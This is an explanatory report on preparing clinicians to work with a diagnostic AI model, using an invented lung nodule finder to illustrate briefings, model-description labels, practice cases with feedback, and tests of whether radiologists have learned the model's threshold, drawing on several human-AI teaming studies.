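| Best evidence | CT nine days later | Panel only |
| Reason for that test | Persistent cough | No CT or biopsy |
| Follow-up | Nodule unchanged after two years | No lung cancer in local records after two years |
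| First answers of radiologists A to E | Yes, yes, yes, yes, yes | Yes, no, yes, no, yes |
| After discussion | Not needed | Still 3 to 2 after two rounds |
| What the panel saw | X-ray, age and symptoms | X-ray, age and symptoms |
| Feedback to clinicians | Right or wrong | Spread of opinion |
| Last checked | 10 December 2026 | 10 December 2026 |

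## Briefing clinicians on the model

Practice cases can't teach clinicians everything they need to know about a model. A radiologist could work through all 100 teaching cases without learning whose diagnoses the model was built on, or that only about one in 80 unflagged X-rays in everyday work has a nodule. A short briefing before she starts the cases can cover both. Studies suggest that such briefings improve clinicians' understanding of a model, but there is much less evidence that they improve decisions.

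### What clinicians ask first

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted more than the reasons behind each prediction. They wanted to know at the outset what the model was like in general, just as they know the standards of a colleague whom they ask for a second opinion. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, sort these requests into four groups:

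- how well the model performs overall, and on the kinds of case that people find difficult
- what information it uses, such as whether it has the patient's history
- its medical point of view, meaning who supplied the answers it learned from and whether it grades cancer conservatively or liberally
- what its developers optimised it for, such as sensitivity rather than specificity, or working with a doctor rather than alone

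When clinicians ask whether a model grades conservatively or liberally, they are asking about its threshold. "The threshold is 0.30" means little to a radiologist who has never seen the scores, but if she is told that the model "flags fainter spots than most of us would send for CT," she will know to expect many flags that look wrong to her. The hospital can check whether that description is true by estimating the threshold implicit in its radiologists' own decisions.

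If nobody explains what a model was optimised for, clinicians will guess, as many radiologists did in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment.

The source of the training answers also affects how much clinicians trust a model. One pathologist told Cai and colleagues that, without knowing how well the model agreed with specialists in urological cancers, he or she might have been more willing to ignore it. The source also suggests which errors a nodule finder is likely to make. A model trained on radiologists' readings of X-rays will probably miss some of the nodules that radiologists miss, whereas one trained on CT results is more likely to find them.

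### Turning accuracy figures into a rule

Cai and colleagues wrote their briefing for 20 pathologists who were about to grade prostate biopsies with and without an AI assistant. They found that common performance measures, such as sensitivity, didn't help the pathologists decide when to rely on the assistant, because the pathologists didn't know their own accuracy on each type of case. If a model is right 80% of the time on a type of biopsy, a pathologist should usually keep her own answer if she is right 90% of the time, and usually reconsider it if she is right 60% of the time.

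The engineers had already begun comparing the model with general pathologists. One of the model's clearest advantages was telling grade group 1, the least severe, from grade group 2, which could help pathologists avoid grading group 1 cancers too high. The pathologists also wanted figures that started from their own first impression. If they thought a cancer was group 2, they wanted to know how likely they were to be grading it too high, and how likely the model was to do the same.

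The team turned this finding into a rule. A pathologist who is unsure whether a cancer is group 1 or group 2, and sees that the assistant chose group 1, should consider its suggestion carefully. The rule doesn't cover cases in which the assistant chooses group 2 or the pathologist is already sure. In the survey after the study, pathologists named the rule as the most useful part of the briefing.

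Other parts of the briefing also needed rewording. When the team asked an engineer what information a model used, the engineer said "images and metadata". The team then asked what a doctor would normally consider that the model didn't receive, and learned that it had no information about how the disease had developed over time.

The briefing also prepared pathologists for strange errors. The model sometimes marked half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, which no pathologist would do. The briefing explained that the model had learned to match visual patterns without any understanding of biology. The team found that this explanation needed one or two concrete examples. Each engineer knew about different errors, so somebody had to compile a list. A hospital that buys its model would have to ask the vendor for this list and add errors from its own testing.

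The team could not answer some questions at first. Pathologists wanted to know how well the model performed on difficult specimens, such as crushed tissue, but nobody had labelled which biopsies were difficult. The pathologists also objected much more strongly to missed cancers than to false alarms, and the team retuned the model to miss fewer cancers. A hospital could learn about such objections early by showing clinicians a draft of the briefing before fixing the threshold.

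### Pathologists who remembered the rule

The 20 pathologists read the briefing as slides before the eight-week study and received a short summary each week. At the end, 17 completed a survey, and nine of them mentioned the rule. The table shows how often each group's grades agreed with specialists' grades.

| Pathologists | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nine who recalled the rule | 71% | 78% |
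| Eight who did not | 69% | 72% |

The difference of six percentage points with the assistant was statistically significant, and the difference of two points without it was not, so the pathologists who recalled the rule were probably not just better at grading. But Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show that the rule caused the improvement. They thought of the comparison only after the study, and they grouped the pathologists by whether they remembered the rule, which all of them had been given.

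Pathologists who were more interested in the assistant may have remembered more of the briefing and also used the assistant more carefully in other ways. Pathologists may also have remembered the rule because it had helped them several times. To test the rule's effect, researchers would have to give it to a random half of the pathologists and compare the two halves on biopsies near the border between groups 1 and 2.

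The survey does show that people forget briefings. Eight of the 17 didn't mention the rule, despite the weekly summaries. One pathologist found the material hard to absorb without seeing the assistant in use, and another thought it would have been worth rereading after a couple of weeks. A hospital could therefore give the briefing on the day practice starts and hand it out again once clinicians have tried the model.

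### Two tutorials for radiologists

In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) compared two tutorials for a program that finds lung nodules on CT scans and predicts whether they are cancerous. The 20 participants, three of whom were still training as radiologists, came from seven Dutch hospitals. Both tutorials used three scans to show obvious cancers, false alarms and missed nodules. The informative tutorial only explained these examples, while the reflective one also included four questions, with feedback on the answers.

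The radiologists answered 11 questions about what the program could and couldn't do. Their average score rose from 5.7 before the tutorial to 8.6 after it, with no significant difference between the tutorial's two versions. Scores didn't change significantly after the radiologists had used the program on seven more scans, so they seem to have learned more from the tutorial than from this brief use. However, there was no comparison group without a tutorial, and some of the gain may have come from answering the questions a second time.

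The radiologists read each of the seven test scans alone and then saw the program's output, for a total of 140 readings. After seeing the output, they changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 readings, their estimate of the chance of cancer in 32 and their follow-up advice in 12. Their follow-up advice was correct in 94 readings before they saw the output and in 100 afterwards. The type of tutorial made no significant difference to how often they changed their answers.

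The study was too small to show that the tutorials were equally good. Ewals and colleagues had planned it to detect a very large difference, such as one group using the advice in 30% of readings and the other in 10%. They calculated that this would take 124 readings, provided that readings by the same radiologist were not much more alike than readings by different ones. For changes to the estimated chance of cancer, though, about 20% of the variation came from differences between radiologists. The usual correction for seven readings each is to divide the sample by

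1 + (7 − 1) × 0.20 = 2.2

so the 140 readings provided about as much information as 64 independent ones. The study could easily have missed a useful difference between the tutorials.

All ten patients in the study had lung cancer, so becoming more suspicious was usually the right response. Radiologists changed their follow-up advice in 12 readings, and in eight of those they brought the next scan forward. The study also can't show whether either tutorial would help a radiologist dismiss a false alarm in a healthy patient.

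Half of the radiologists also saw a list of each nodule's features, such as its size and margins, as an explanation of the program's prediction. Their trust in the program fell as they used it, and some had noticed that nodules with similar features received different predictions. Two expert radiologists had written the lists for the study, so the lists did not show the program's own reasons. Near any threshold, clinicians will also see similar cases receive different predictions, and a briefing can tell them to expect this.

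The program also showed how often its predictions were right. It labelled a prediction of cancer "high confidence" when it had a 38% chance of being correct, and "low confidence" when it had a 25% chance. Radiologists found these percentages hard to interpret. A briefing should avoid calling a flag "high confidence" if most such flags are false alarms.

### Model descriptions written for clinicians

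A hospital may not have to collect all the facts for its briefing itself. Google introduced the model card, a one- or two-page description, mainly for developers, of a model's purpose, training data and performance. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea for clinicians in a label called Model Facts, which explains how and when to use a model's output and when not to. The first label described Sepsis Watch, a model for sepsis, which is a life-threatening reaction to infection.

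The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) has since expanded the label to include the information that a US regulation on health software called for (DIHI, *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*). The new template, DIHI's *Model Facts* (2025), has entries for clinical trials, the model's effect on care, and who carried out external testing. Knowing who did the testing is useful because a vendor's own tests are weaker evidence than someone else's.

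The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health organisations and technology companies, has its own model card, meant mainly for transparency, for example when a hospital buys or oversees a model (CHAI, 2024). CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025) reports that 36 health systems and suppliers were moving ahead with the cards by March 2025. However, *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a 2026 European interview study, reports that model cards are not yet in wide use and that clinicians lack relevant information from manufacturers. It calls for a mandatory document like a medicine's package leaflet.

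In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) showed three kinds of model description to eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. The three were a model card, a Model Facts label, and a description that followed TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models in journals. The participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the model card least. But Model Facts left out things they wanted, including the number of patients in the training data and who had been excluded.

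The clinicians said the area under the ROC curve wasn't enough. One pointed out that a model with an area of 0.88 could still have the wrong balance of sensitivity and specificity for the question at hand. Several participants preferred sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold, or counts of false positives and false negatives. Clinicians also wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on, but nobody can determine that from these measures without also weighing the harms.

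The participants wanted specific warnings, such as "Not for patients with a BMI over 30", rather than a general statement about limitations. They disagreed about pop-up warnings, which some clinicians expected their colleagues to ignore. Most of all, they wanted a short summary inside the software, with more detail for anyone who looked for it. One clinician thought people would remember a presentation better if they could use the model on the same day.

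These are opinions about documents from a small group that included only one radiologist. Mingels and colleagues didn't test whether anyone understood the descriptions or made better decisions after reading them. They cite an earlier study in which health workers failed to understand the performance table in a Model Facts label.

A newer template lists the performance figures a developer claims beside those that others have confirmed. Lohachab, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, illustrate the need for this with a widely used sepsis model. Its developer reported areas under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, while an independent test found 0.63. In an example card for a lung disease model, four performance figures appear as "claimed" and the validated figures are still pending. The researchers tested the template with example cards and technical experiments, but not with clinicians.

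Of these documents, Model Facts is the best starting point for a briefing, but the hospital still needs to add its own test results and instructions that fit its threshold, neither of which a vendor can supply. Clinicians will also need to see the model in use. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff said that trust grows through consistent performance, a targeted introduction and real cases.

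### From an operating point to instructions

The invented nodule finder has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. To turn these figures into instructions, the hospital can start from the radiologist's own impression, as the pathologists wanted. Suppose she sees a faint spot and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is a nodule. The likelihood ratio for each range of scores shows how far the model should change her mind:

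| Model's output | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.35 or more | 12.3 | 84% |
| 0.30 to just under 0.35 | 1.33 | 36% |
| 0.25 to just under 0.30 | 0.75 | 24% |
| No flag, score unknown | 0.11 | 5% |

The calculation treats her impression and the model's score as independent evidence, but both come from the same X-ray, so the true chances are probably closer to 30%. The hospital could measure the true chances by running the model on old X-rays that radiologists had reported as "possible nodule" and for which it has reliable answers.

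A score just above the threshold barely changes the clinician's estimate of the chance of a nodule, so she should look for other evidence. If she still can't rule out a nodule, a CT scan is reasonable, because the hospital considers one worthwhile when that chance is above 10%.

A missing flag is harder to interpret. Suppose the software shows a score beside each flag but none for unflagged X-rays. Averaged over all unflagged X-rays, a missing flag would lower her estimate to 5%. But this X-ray has a visible spot, so it is more likely than most to have scored just under the threshold. If it did, the chance would still be 24%. She should therefore not dismiss a suspicious spot just because the model didn't flag it.

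The briefing can leave out the likelihood ratios and give each figure as a number of patients, followed by what to do. It might read:

> **Nodule finder 2.1: main hospital, adult outpatients**
>
> The model looks for lung nodules of 6 mm or more. It uses only today's X-ray, not the patient's symptoms or earlier images. It learned from X-rays of patients who also had a CT scan.
>
> We set it to flag readily because we consider a missed nodule nine times as bad as a needless CT scan. It flags fainter spots than most of us would send for CT, so expect to disagree with many of its flags.
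>
> Out of every 100 X-rays, it flags about 18, nine from patients with a nodule and nine from patients without. It misses about one more patient with a nodule.
>
> 1. Read the X-ray yourself before you look at the model's output.
> 2. If the score is 0.35 or more, nearly six in ten patients have a nodule. Order a CT scan unless you can explain the spot, for example as a nipple shadow.
> 3. If the score is from 0.30 to just under 0.35, about one in eight has a nodule. Look again and compare earlier X-rays. If you still can't rule out a nodule, order a CT scan.
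> 4. If there is no flag, about one in 80 has a nodule. If you see a suspicious spot, do what you would have done without the model.
> 5. Always check behind the heart, where the model misses nodules.
>
> A score of 0.32 does not mean a 32% chance of a nodule. The model may flag only one of two spots that look the same to you, because one scored 0.31 and the other 0.29.
>
> Don't use the model for children, inpatients or X-rays from outside rooms 1 and 2. We haven't tested it on them.
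>
> We fixed the threshold at 0.30 on 1 December 2026. If it changes, we will replace this page. Report odd results to the head of chest radiology.

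## Practice on cases with feedback

After reading the briefing, clinicians can start on the 100 teaching cases. The quickest method is to show each case with the model's output and the correct answer, as a vendor did with 100 mammograms for the readers Warren and colleagues studied. But a radiologist who sees everything at once never has to say what she expected the model to do, so a wrong idea about its threshold can go unnoticed. A slower method is to ask for her own answer and her prediction of the model's output, then show her the correct answer and the actual output. Researchers have tested several parts of this method, almost always on people who aren't clinicians.

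### One practice trial

Suppose a radiologist opens an X-ray with a faint spot in the upper right lung. The trial has five steps:

1. She reads the X-ray without the model. She puts the chance of a nodule at about 5% and wouldn't order a CT scan.
2. She predicts whether the model will flag the X-ray, and says it won't.
3. The software shows a flag and a score of 0.32.
4. She makes her final decision. The briefing tells her to look again when a score is this close to the threshold, so she checks an earlier X-ray, finds the same spot and still doesn't order a CT.
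5. She sees the correct answer, which is that a CT found no nodule. She also sees a matched X-ray with an equally faint spot, which scored 0.28 and got no flag.

The clinician first reads each case alone and records her opinion, before the model can influence it. Over many cases, these first answers show where she is more or less accurate than the model. The pathologists in Cai and colleagues' study needed this information.

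The prediction tests her understanding of the model. In this trial she judged the patient correctly but predicted the model's output incorrectly. The feedback should report these results separately, because a screen that said only "correct" would hide her wrong prediction. If she keeps predicting no flag and then seeing one, she will learn that the model flags more readily than she does.

The clinician's final decision shows how she uses the model's output. She might predict the model's flags very well and still order too many CT scans because of them.

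Without the matched X-ray, she might generalize too much from one case and conclude that the model flags every spot this faint. Each pair uses two X-rays, so the 100 teaching cases make 80 trials. In half of the pairs, she should read the flagged X-ray and then see the unflagged one, and in the other half the order should be reversed. Known errors can also be paired. After a missed nodule behind the heart, for example, the screen could show a nodule of the same size that the model flagged in open lung.

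### Evidence for the separate steps

The best evidence for feedback on predictions comes from a fairly old study, *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017). Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues asked online workers to predict how a model would answer questions about photographs, such as "What room is this?" Some workers saw the model's actual answer after each of 50 practice predictions, while others made the same predictions without feedback. All then made 50 more predictions without feedback.

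Feedback raised workers' accuracy from about 63% to 76% when they predicted whether the model would be right, and from 21% to 51% when they predicted its exact answer. Part of the second gain came from learning which answers the model gave most often, but always choosing the most common one for each question would have scored only 31%. The comparison was small, with two people for each question in each condition. Both groups made predictions and differed only in whether they got feedback, so the comparison can't show whether people learn more by predicting than by watching.

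The same study gives a reason to practise on single cases. In another version, workers practised on groups of four to 16 photographs to which the model had given the same answer. They got 69% correct during practice, compared with 49% for single photographs, but only 42% in the test, compared with 51%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that looking for what a group had in common distracted workers from the details of each photograph. A radiologist should therefore read one X-ray and make her prediction before she sees the X-ray paired with it.

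Some direct evidence supports showing a similar case. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) found in *Won't you see my neighbor?* that people predicted an image classifier's success better when they also saw the images the classifier treated as most similar. Seeing those images may also have changed how people classified the original image themselves. That is a reason to have clinicians record their own reading first, although the study didn't test that order.

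Most of these experiments test whether people can predict if a model will be right. *DIVINE* (2021) is a rare test of whether people can learn where a model's output changes. Twenty people saw five or ten points on a grid, coloured by the class a model had assigned, and drew a line where they thought the classes divided. Their lines were closer to the true one when an algorithm had chosen influential, varied points than when the points were random. This supports choosing teaching cases deliberately, but the result may not carry over to X-rays, which have far more features than points on a grid.

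In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, adding explanations to the feedback, either the model's confidence or a map of the parts of the photograph it had used, made no significant difference. The researchers had tried the task themselves and found it easy to see patterns in the maps that weren't there.

### A learner who remembers similar cases

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents a method for choosing practice cases. The method is based on a simple theory that people decide whether to rely on an AI by remembering similar cases and doing what would have worked then. If they can't recall a similar case, they follow their existing habit, such as using the AI only when they feel unsure.

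In the mathematical version, each practice case has a lesson, either "rely on the AI" or "don't", and a radius within which the person applies it. For a new case, the person considers every practice case whose radius includes it. They then take a weighted vote of the lessons, with each practice case weighted by its similarity to the new case.

Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow beside the heart and remembers three practice cases. She learned to overrule the model from one, which has a similarity of 0.9 to the new case, and to follow it from the other two, which have similarities of 0.5 and 0.3. The similarities total 0.9 for overruling the model and 0.8 for following it, so she overrules it, even though only one of the three cases supports doing so.

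The teacher's task is to find the few cases that would most improve such a person's decisions. Trying every possible combination would take too long, so the method is greedy, meaning that it adds the most useful case at each step:

1. Start with no practice cases, so that the simulated person follows habit alone.
2. For each candidate case and each possible radius, calculate how many errors the person would make after learning from it.
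3. Add the case and radius that reduce errors the most.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the set is large enough.

The method has to recalculate after each choice because different cases can prevent some of the same errors. Suppose that, on their own, case A would prevent six errors, case B five and case C four, but A would also prevent three of B's five. After A is chosen, B would prevent only two more errors and C would still prevent four, so the method picks C next.

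Mozannar and colleagues proved that, if people apply each lesson only where it holds, the cases chosen by this greedy shortcut achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reduction in errors that the best possible set of the same size would achieve. For example, if people make 100 errors from habit alone and the best set would cut that to 60, the greedy set leaves at most about 75.

The method also depends on knowing how accurate the person is on different kinds of case. In simulations with 30 practice cases, a learner taught with that information ended up 6.4 percentage points less accurate than someone who always made the best choice. Without it, the gap was 13.5 points, not much better than the 16.7 points with no teaching. Leaving out information about the learner's habits made little difference. A hospital using the method would therefore need its radiologists' unaided readings, which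 the first step of each practice trial provides.

Mozannar and colleagues' method has two more steps that help people apply a lesson to the right range of cases. After each practice case, people see one example just inside the radius and another just outside it, where the opposite action is best. They then write the lesson in their own words. The matched X-rays on either side of the threshold serve a similar purpose, but they show where the model's output changes rather than where the best action changes.

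### Half of the workers learned the lesson

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on 150 crowd workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, so a correct lesson would be something like "the AI is bad at soccer".

Fifty workers practised on nine examples chosen by the method. Another 50 practised on examples chosen by LIME, an existing method, and also wrote lessons, but they didn't see the contrasting examples. The last 50 had no practice. Everyone then answered 15 questions and could hand any of them to the AI. Only the workers without practice could see the AI's answer before deciding, so the others had to rely on what they had learned.

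The table gives the average score for how closely an answer's words matched the correct answer, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Workers | All questions | Answered themselves | Handed to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught with the new method | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Taught with LIME examples | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| Untaught, but able to see the AI's answer | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

Overall, workers taught with the new method did no better than untaught workers. They were better at recognising questions they should answer themselves, but they also handed over more questions that the AI got wrong. The comparison put them at a disadvantage, because untaught workers could read the AI's answer and reject it if it looked silly. Untaught workers may also have handed over questions to save effort when the AI's answer matched their own, which would have raised their score on the questions they handed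 over.

Only 25 of the 50 workers wrote accurate lessons, compared with 14 of the 50 who had LIME examples. The 25 with accurate lessons scored 62.8 overall, while the other 25 in their group scored 53.5. This gap may exist because more careful workers did better at everything, which may also be true of the pathologists who remembered their briefing's rule. The workers who wrote accurate lessons didn't always follow them.

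The experiment also can't show whether writing a lesson helps, because both taught groups wrote one. Asking clinicians to write one is still worthwhile, because a supervisor can read and correct it. For example, a radiologist who sees the model miss a small nodule behind the heart might write "the model is bad at small nodules", which is too broad.

### Finding the situations that people misjudge

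The 2021 method left people to work out the lessons for themselves, which half of them failed to do. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that tells people each lesson. It searches for groups of similar cases, called regions, in which people rely on the AI too much or too little.

The method first requires records of how well people perform alone and when they choose to use the AI. The researchers collected these from 25 people who looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. A program then placed similar photographs close together in a mathematical space and searched for the region where changing when people used the AI would prevent the most errors. After finding one region, it searched for the next, counting only the errors that remained.

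A language model then described each region in words, starting from the captions of 15 photographs inside the region and five outside it. The program found the outside photograph that fitted the description best and the inside photograph that fitted it worst, and the model revised the description to account for both. In one example, the first description was of a highway at night in various kinds of weather. After two corrections, the description also included that the road was uncongested, which had been missing because captions mention cars but not their absence.

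People practised on one photograph from each region with the AI's output visible. They learned whether they and the AI had been right, then saw the region's description, more photographs from it, and advice on whether to use the AI there. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice exam questions, with the language model GPT-3.5 as the AI. Some people did not practice but saw the description and advice on the screen whenever a test case fell into a known region. Everyone received a page of facts about the AI, so the results measure what practice or advice added to that page. The table gives the share of correct answers.

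| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no practice | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Practice on the regions | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Advice on the screen, no practice | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Practice and advice on the screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Practice with feedback but no descriptions | 80.4% | – |

Practice raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, which remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With practice, people also spent less time on each photograph (5.9 seconds compared with 7.8). Practice made no difference on the exam questions.

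People who had only the advice did 4.2 points better on traffic lights and 5.2 points worse on exam questions than people with no practice or advice, but neither difference was significant after correction. The study also doesn't show that practice is better than advice alone for traffic lights, because the two differed by only 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.2. People who practiced with descriptions did 2.2 points better than people who practiced without them. That difference could also be chance, and the version without descriptions used regions from a different program.

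The traffic-light task is closer to radiology because people and the AI were about equally accurate, so each could correct some of the other's errors. On the exam questions, people were much less accurate than the AI, so someone told to ignore it may only be able to guess. Mozannar and colleagues also suspect that GPT-3.5's convincing explanations made the practice less effective.

### Rules that people apply to the wrong cases

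Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons the exam lessons had failed. They found that GPT-3.5's errors fell into groups large enough to teach, but that Mozannar and colleagues' program described such groups only moderately well. They then gave the same lessons to 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and asked them when they would use the AI. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating its failures.

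Accuracy at anticipating failures fell sharply on some topics, which the average doesn't show. It rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. People seem to have applied some of the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. The study also had no comparison group, and everyone answered the same questions before and after the lessons. Still, it shows that people can learn something about an AI's errors without becoming more accurate at the task.

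Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide which errors are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall into a group, and the error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in the group divided by the number of right ones. Here are both measures for the invented nodule finder, per 1,000 X-rays:

| Score | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
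| 0.35 or more | 63 | 86 | 63% | 0.73 |
| 0.30 to just under 0.35 | 27 | 4 | 27% | 6.75 |
| 0.25 to just under 0.30 | 3 | 36 | 3% | 0.08 |
| Under 0.25 | 7 | 774 | 7% | 0.01 |

They treated an error ratio of 0.5 or more as worth teaching, which here would cover both groups of flagged X-rays. But they note that a lower ratio can matter in medicine. The ten errors in the bottom two rows are all missed nodules, each of which the hospital considers nine times as harmful as a false alarm. A lesson about nodules behind the heart is therefore worthwhile even though the model is rarely wrong on unflagged X-rays. "Nodules behind the heart" is also a good description because radiologists can tell which X-rays it covers. "Subtle nodules" would increase the risk of the kind of mistake that people made with the moral scenarios.

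### When a threshold can be learned

Even good practice cases can't teach clinicians a pattern they have no way to see. Bansal and colleagues varied how regular the assistant's errors were in their game about defective objects. In one version, the assistant was wrong about every small circle. In two others, it was wrong about 85% and 70% of one kind of object, respectively, and right about all other kinds. Workers improved with practice in all three versions, but irregular errors made them slower to trust the assistant when it was right.

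In the hardest version, the assistant was wrong about 85% of the objects of that kind and 15% of the others. Workers barely improved, and even late in the game only about half made the best choice. They also scored lower when the errors followed two patterns instead of one, or when the objects had more features.

Part of the problem in the hardest version may have been the pay. Because accepting a wrong judgement cost 16 cents and accepting a right one earned only 4, accepting outside the error pattern earned an average of

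0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent

compared with 4 cents when the assistant was always right there. A worker who had learned the pattern perfectly would still have lost money often, and might have started to doubt it.

Half of the nodule finder's flags are wrong, and so are about one in 80 of its unflagged results. Both kinds of error are irregular, so apart from a few clear patterns, such as nodules behind the heart, radiologists probably won't learn from practice which individual outputs are wrong. They will do better to learn how often each kind of output is wrong.

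The threshold is more regular, because an unchanged model should give the same X-ray the same score every time. It can still look random to a radiologist if the score depends on something she can't see. Bansal and colleagues call this a representation mismatch. The software upgrade in the Scottish mammography service may be an example, because it affected the model but hardly affected the human readers. Practice on the old images would not have prepared readers for the change.

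A hospital can check beforehand whether the nodule finder's threshold follows visible features. Two radiologists could look at 200 past X-rays with a visible spot and, without seeing the model's output, grade how conspicuous each spot is from 1 to 5. The hospital would then count the flags at each grade. Two invented results show the difference:

| Grade | Flagged, if the threshold is learnable | Flagged, if it isn't |
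|---|---|---|
| 1 (barely visible) | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 55% |
| 5 (obvious) | 95% | 60% |

In the middle column, the threshold lies at about grade 3, and radiologists can learn this from examples. In the last column, how conspicuous a spot is is a poor predictor of whether the model will flag it. The hospital could test whether other features, such as size or position, predict this better. If none does, it should teach radiologists only how much weight to give a flag or its absence.

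Even in the learnable version, the model flags only half of the spots at grade 3. The matched pairs come from this range, and the two X-rays in each pair look alike by design. A radiologist who has learned all she can from practice will still predict only about half of the pairs correctly. Somebody should tell her this in advance, or she may keep searching for a difference that isn't there.

Many people also fail to learn a simple rule based on a feature they can see. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 online participants to predict how a simulated classifier would label wavy lines. A peak in one part of the line meant class A, and a dip there meant class B. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants who saw a coloured overlay on the correct part of the line predicted 69% of new labels correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.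 Some were highly accurate, while others were still close to chance, and only 14 of the 51 could describe the feature that the classifier used.

When the overlay covered only 70% of the right part, average accuracy fell to 54% and nobody scored above 75%. Many imaging products mark suspicious areas with a box or a coloured map, and these marks may make a model's behaviour harder to learn if they are often slightly inaccurate.

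### Little evidence from clinicians

Experiments on teaching people how a model behaves still use mainly lay participants. Searches found no trials from 2025 or 2026 that taught clinicians a diagnostic model's behaviour through practice with feedback. Recent studies of AI in clinician training mostly test whether the AI makes clinicians better at diagnosis.

*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) followed trainees through four rounds of exams on ultrasound images. One group that trained with AI found between 68% and 72% of clefts in a fixed set of 200 cases, compared with 55% to 63% for a similar group that trained without it. A review, *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasounds. Those who practised with software scored an average of 52, compared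 with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. Neither study measured what the trainees knew about the AI.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) is slightly more relevant. It found that novices who practised cancer diagnosis with AI departed from its classification much more often when it was wrong than when it was right. They could have done this by learning to recognise cancer, without learning anything about the AI's weaknesses.

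One study in routine care suggests that clinicians can learn what triggers a model's warnings. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a program that gave red alerts about possible mistakes during patient visits. The share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who didn't. The researchers think the alerts taught clinicians to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned what triggers a red alert, and the figures can't separate the two effects.

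Radiologists say they learn a model's weak points through use. One told Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong that colleagues learn where the AI often goes wrong and recheck those areas more carefully. They learn this on real patients, often without finding out the correct answer promptly, so practice on past cases should be safer and faster. But nobody seems to have compared the two.

Radiologists might learn faster than crowd workers because they already know which features of an X-ray matter. But they might learn more slowly, because they have strong habits and may see an unexpected flag as the model's mistake instead of evidence about its threshold. A hospital should therefore use the crowd workers' results as a guide when designing its practice sessions, and measure what its own clinicians learn.

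### Running the sessions

At two minutes each, 80 trials take two hours and 40 minutes, so most departments would need to spread them over several sessions. The first session should include some of the model's errors, to keep clinicians from overrating it at the start, as the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment did.

Seeing too many errors can instead make clinicians trust the model too little. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people used an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors, and that it made no significant difference whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks. Radiologists who see the nodule finder fail on 32 of 100 X-rays could react the same way, even if they know that the hospital chose difficult cases. This is another reason to repeat the model's real accuracy in the feedback and to finish with the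 30 randomly chosen X-rays.

Before those last 30, clinicians could repeat the trials where they misjudged a known kind of error, as people did in the traffic-light study. Repeating the matched pairs would be less useful, because a radiologist could remember which X-ray had the flag.

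## Testing whether clinicians have learned the threshold

After practice, the hospital can test each clinician on the 60 X-rays it kept back, without telling her the answers. It should separately measure whether she knows where the model's threshold lies, whether she makes good decisions with its output, and how much she trusts it, because one can change without the others. In the study by Ewals and colleagues, the tutorials that improved radiologists' knowledge of a lung nodule program didn't significantly change their trust in it, which they rated on 12 statements such as "This model is trustworthy".

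### Predicting the model's output

To test whether a radiologist has learned the threshold, the hospital shows them X-rays without the model's output and asks whether the model will flag each one. Researchers call this forward simulation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) tests both this and counterfactual simulation, in which people change a case to get a different output from the model. For X-rays, that might mean asking how much fainter a spot would have to be before the model stopped flagging it, but the hospital couldn't check the answer without editing the image.

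The radiologist should finish all her predictions before she sees any output. If the software showed her the output after each prediction, she would be learning the threshold during the test. The test of her decisions should come afterwards, because she has to see the output to take it.

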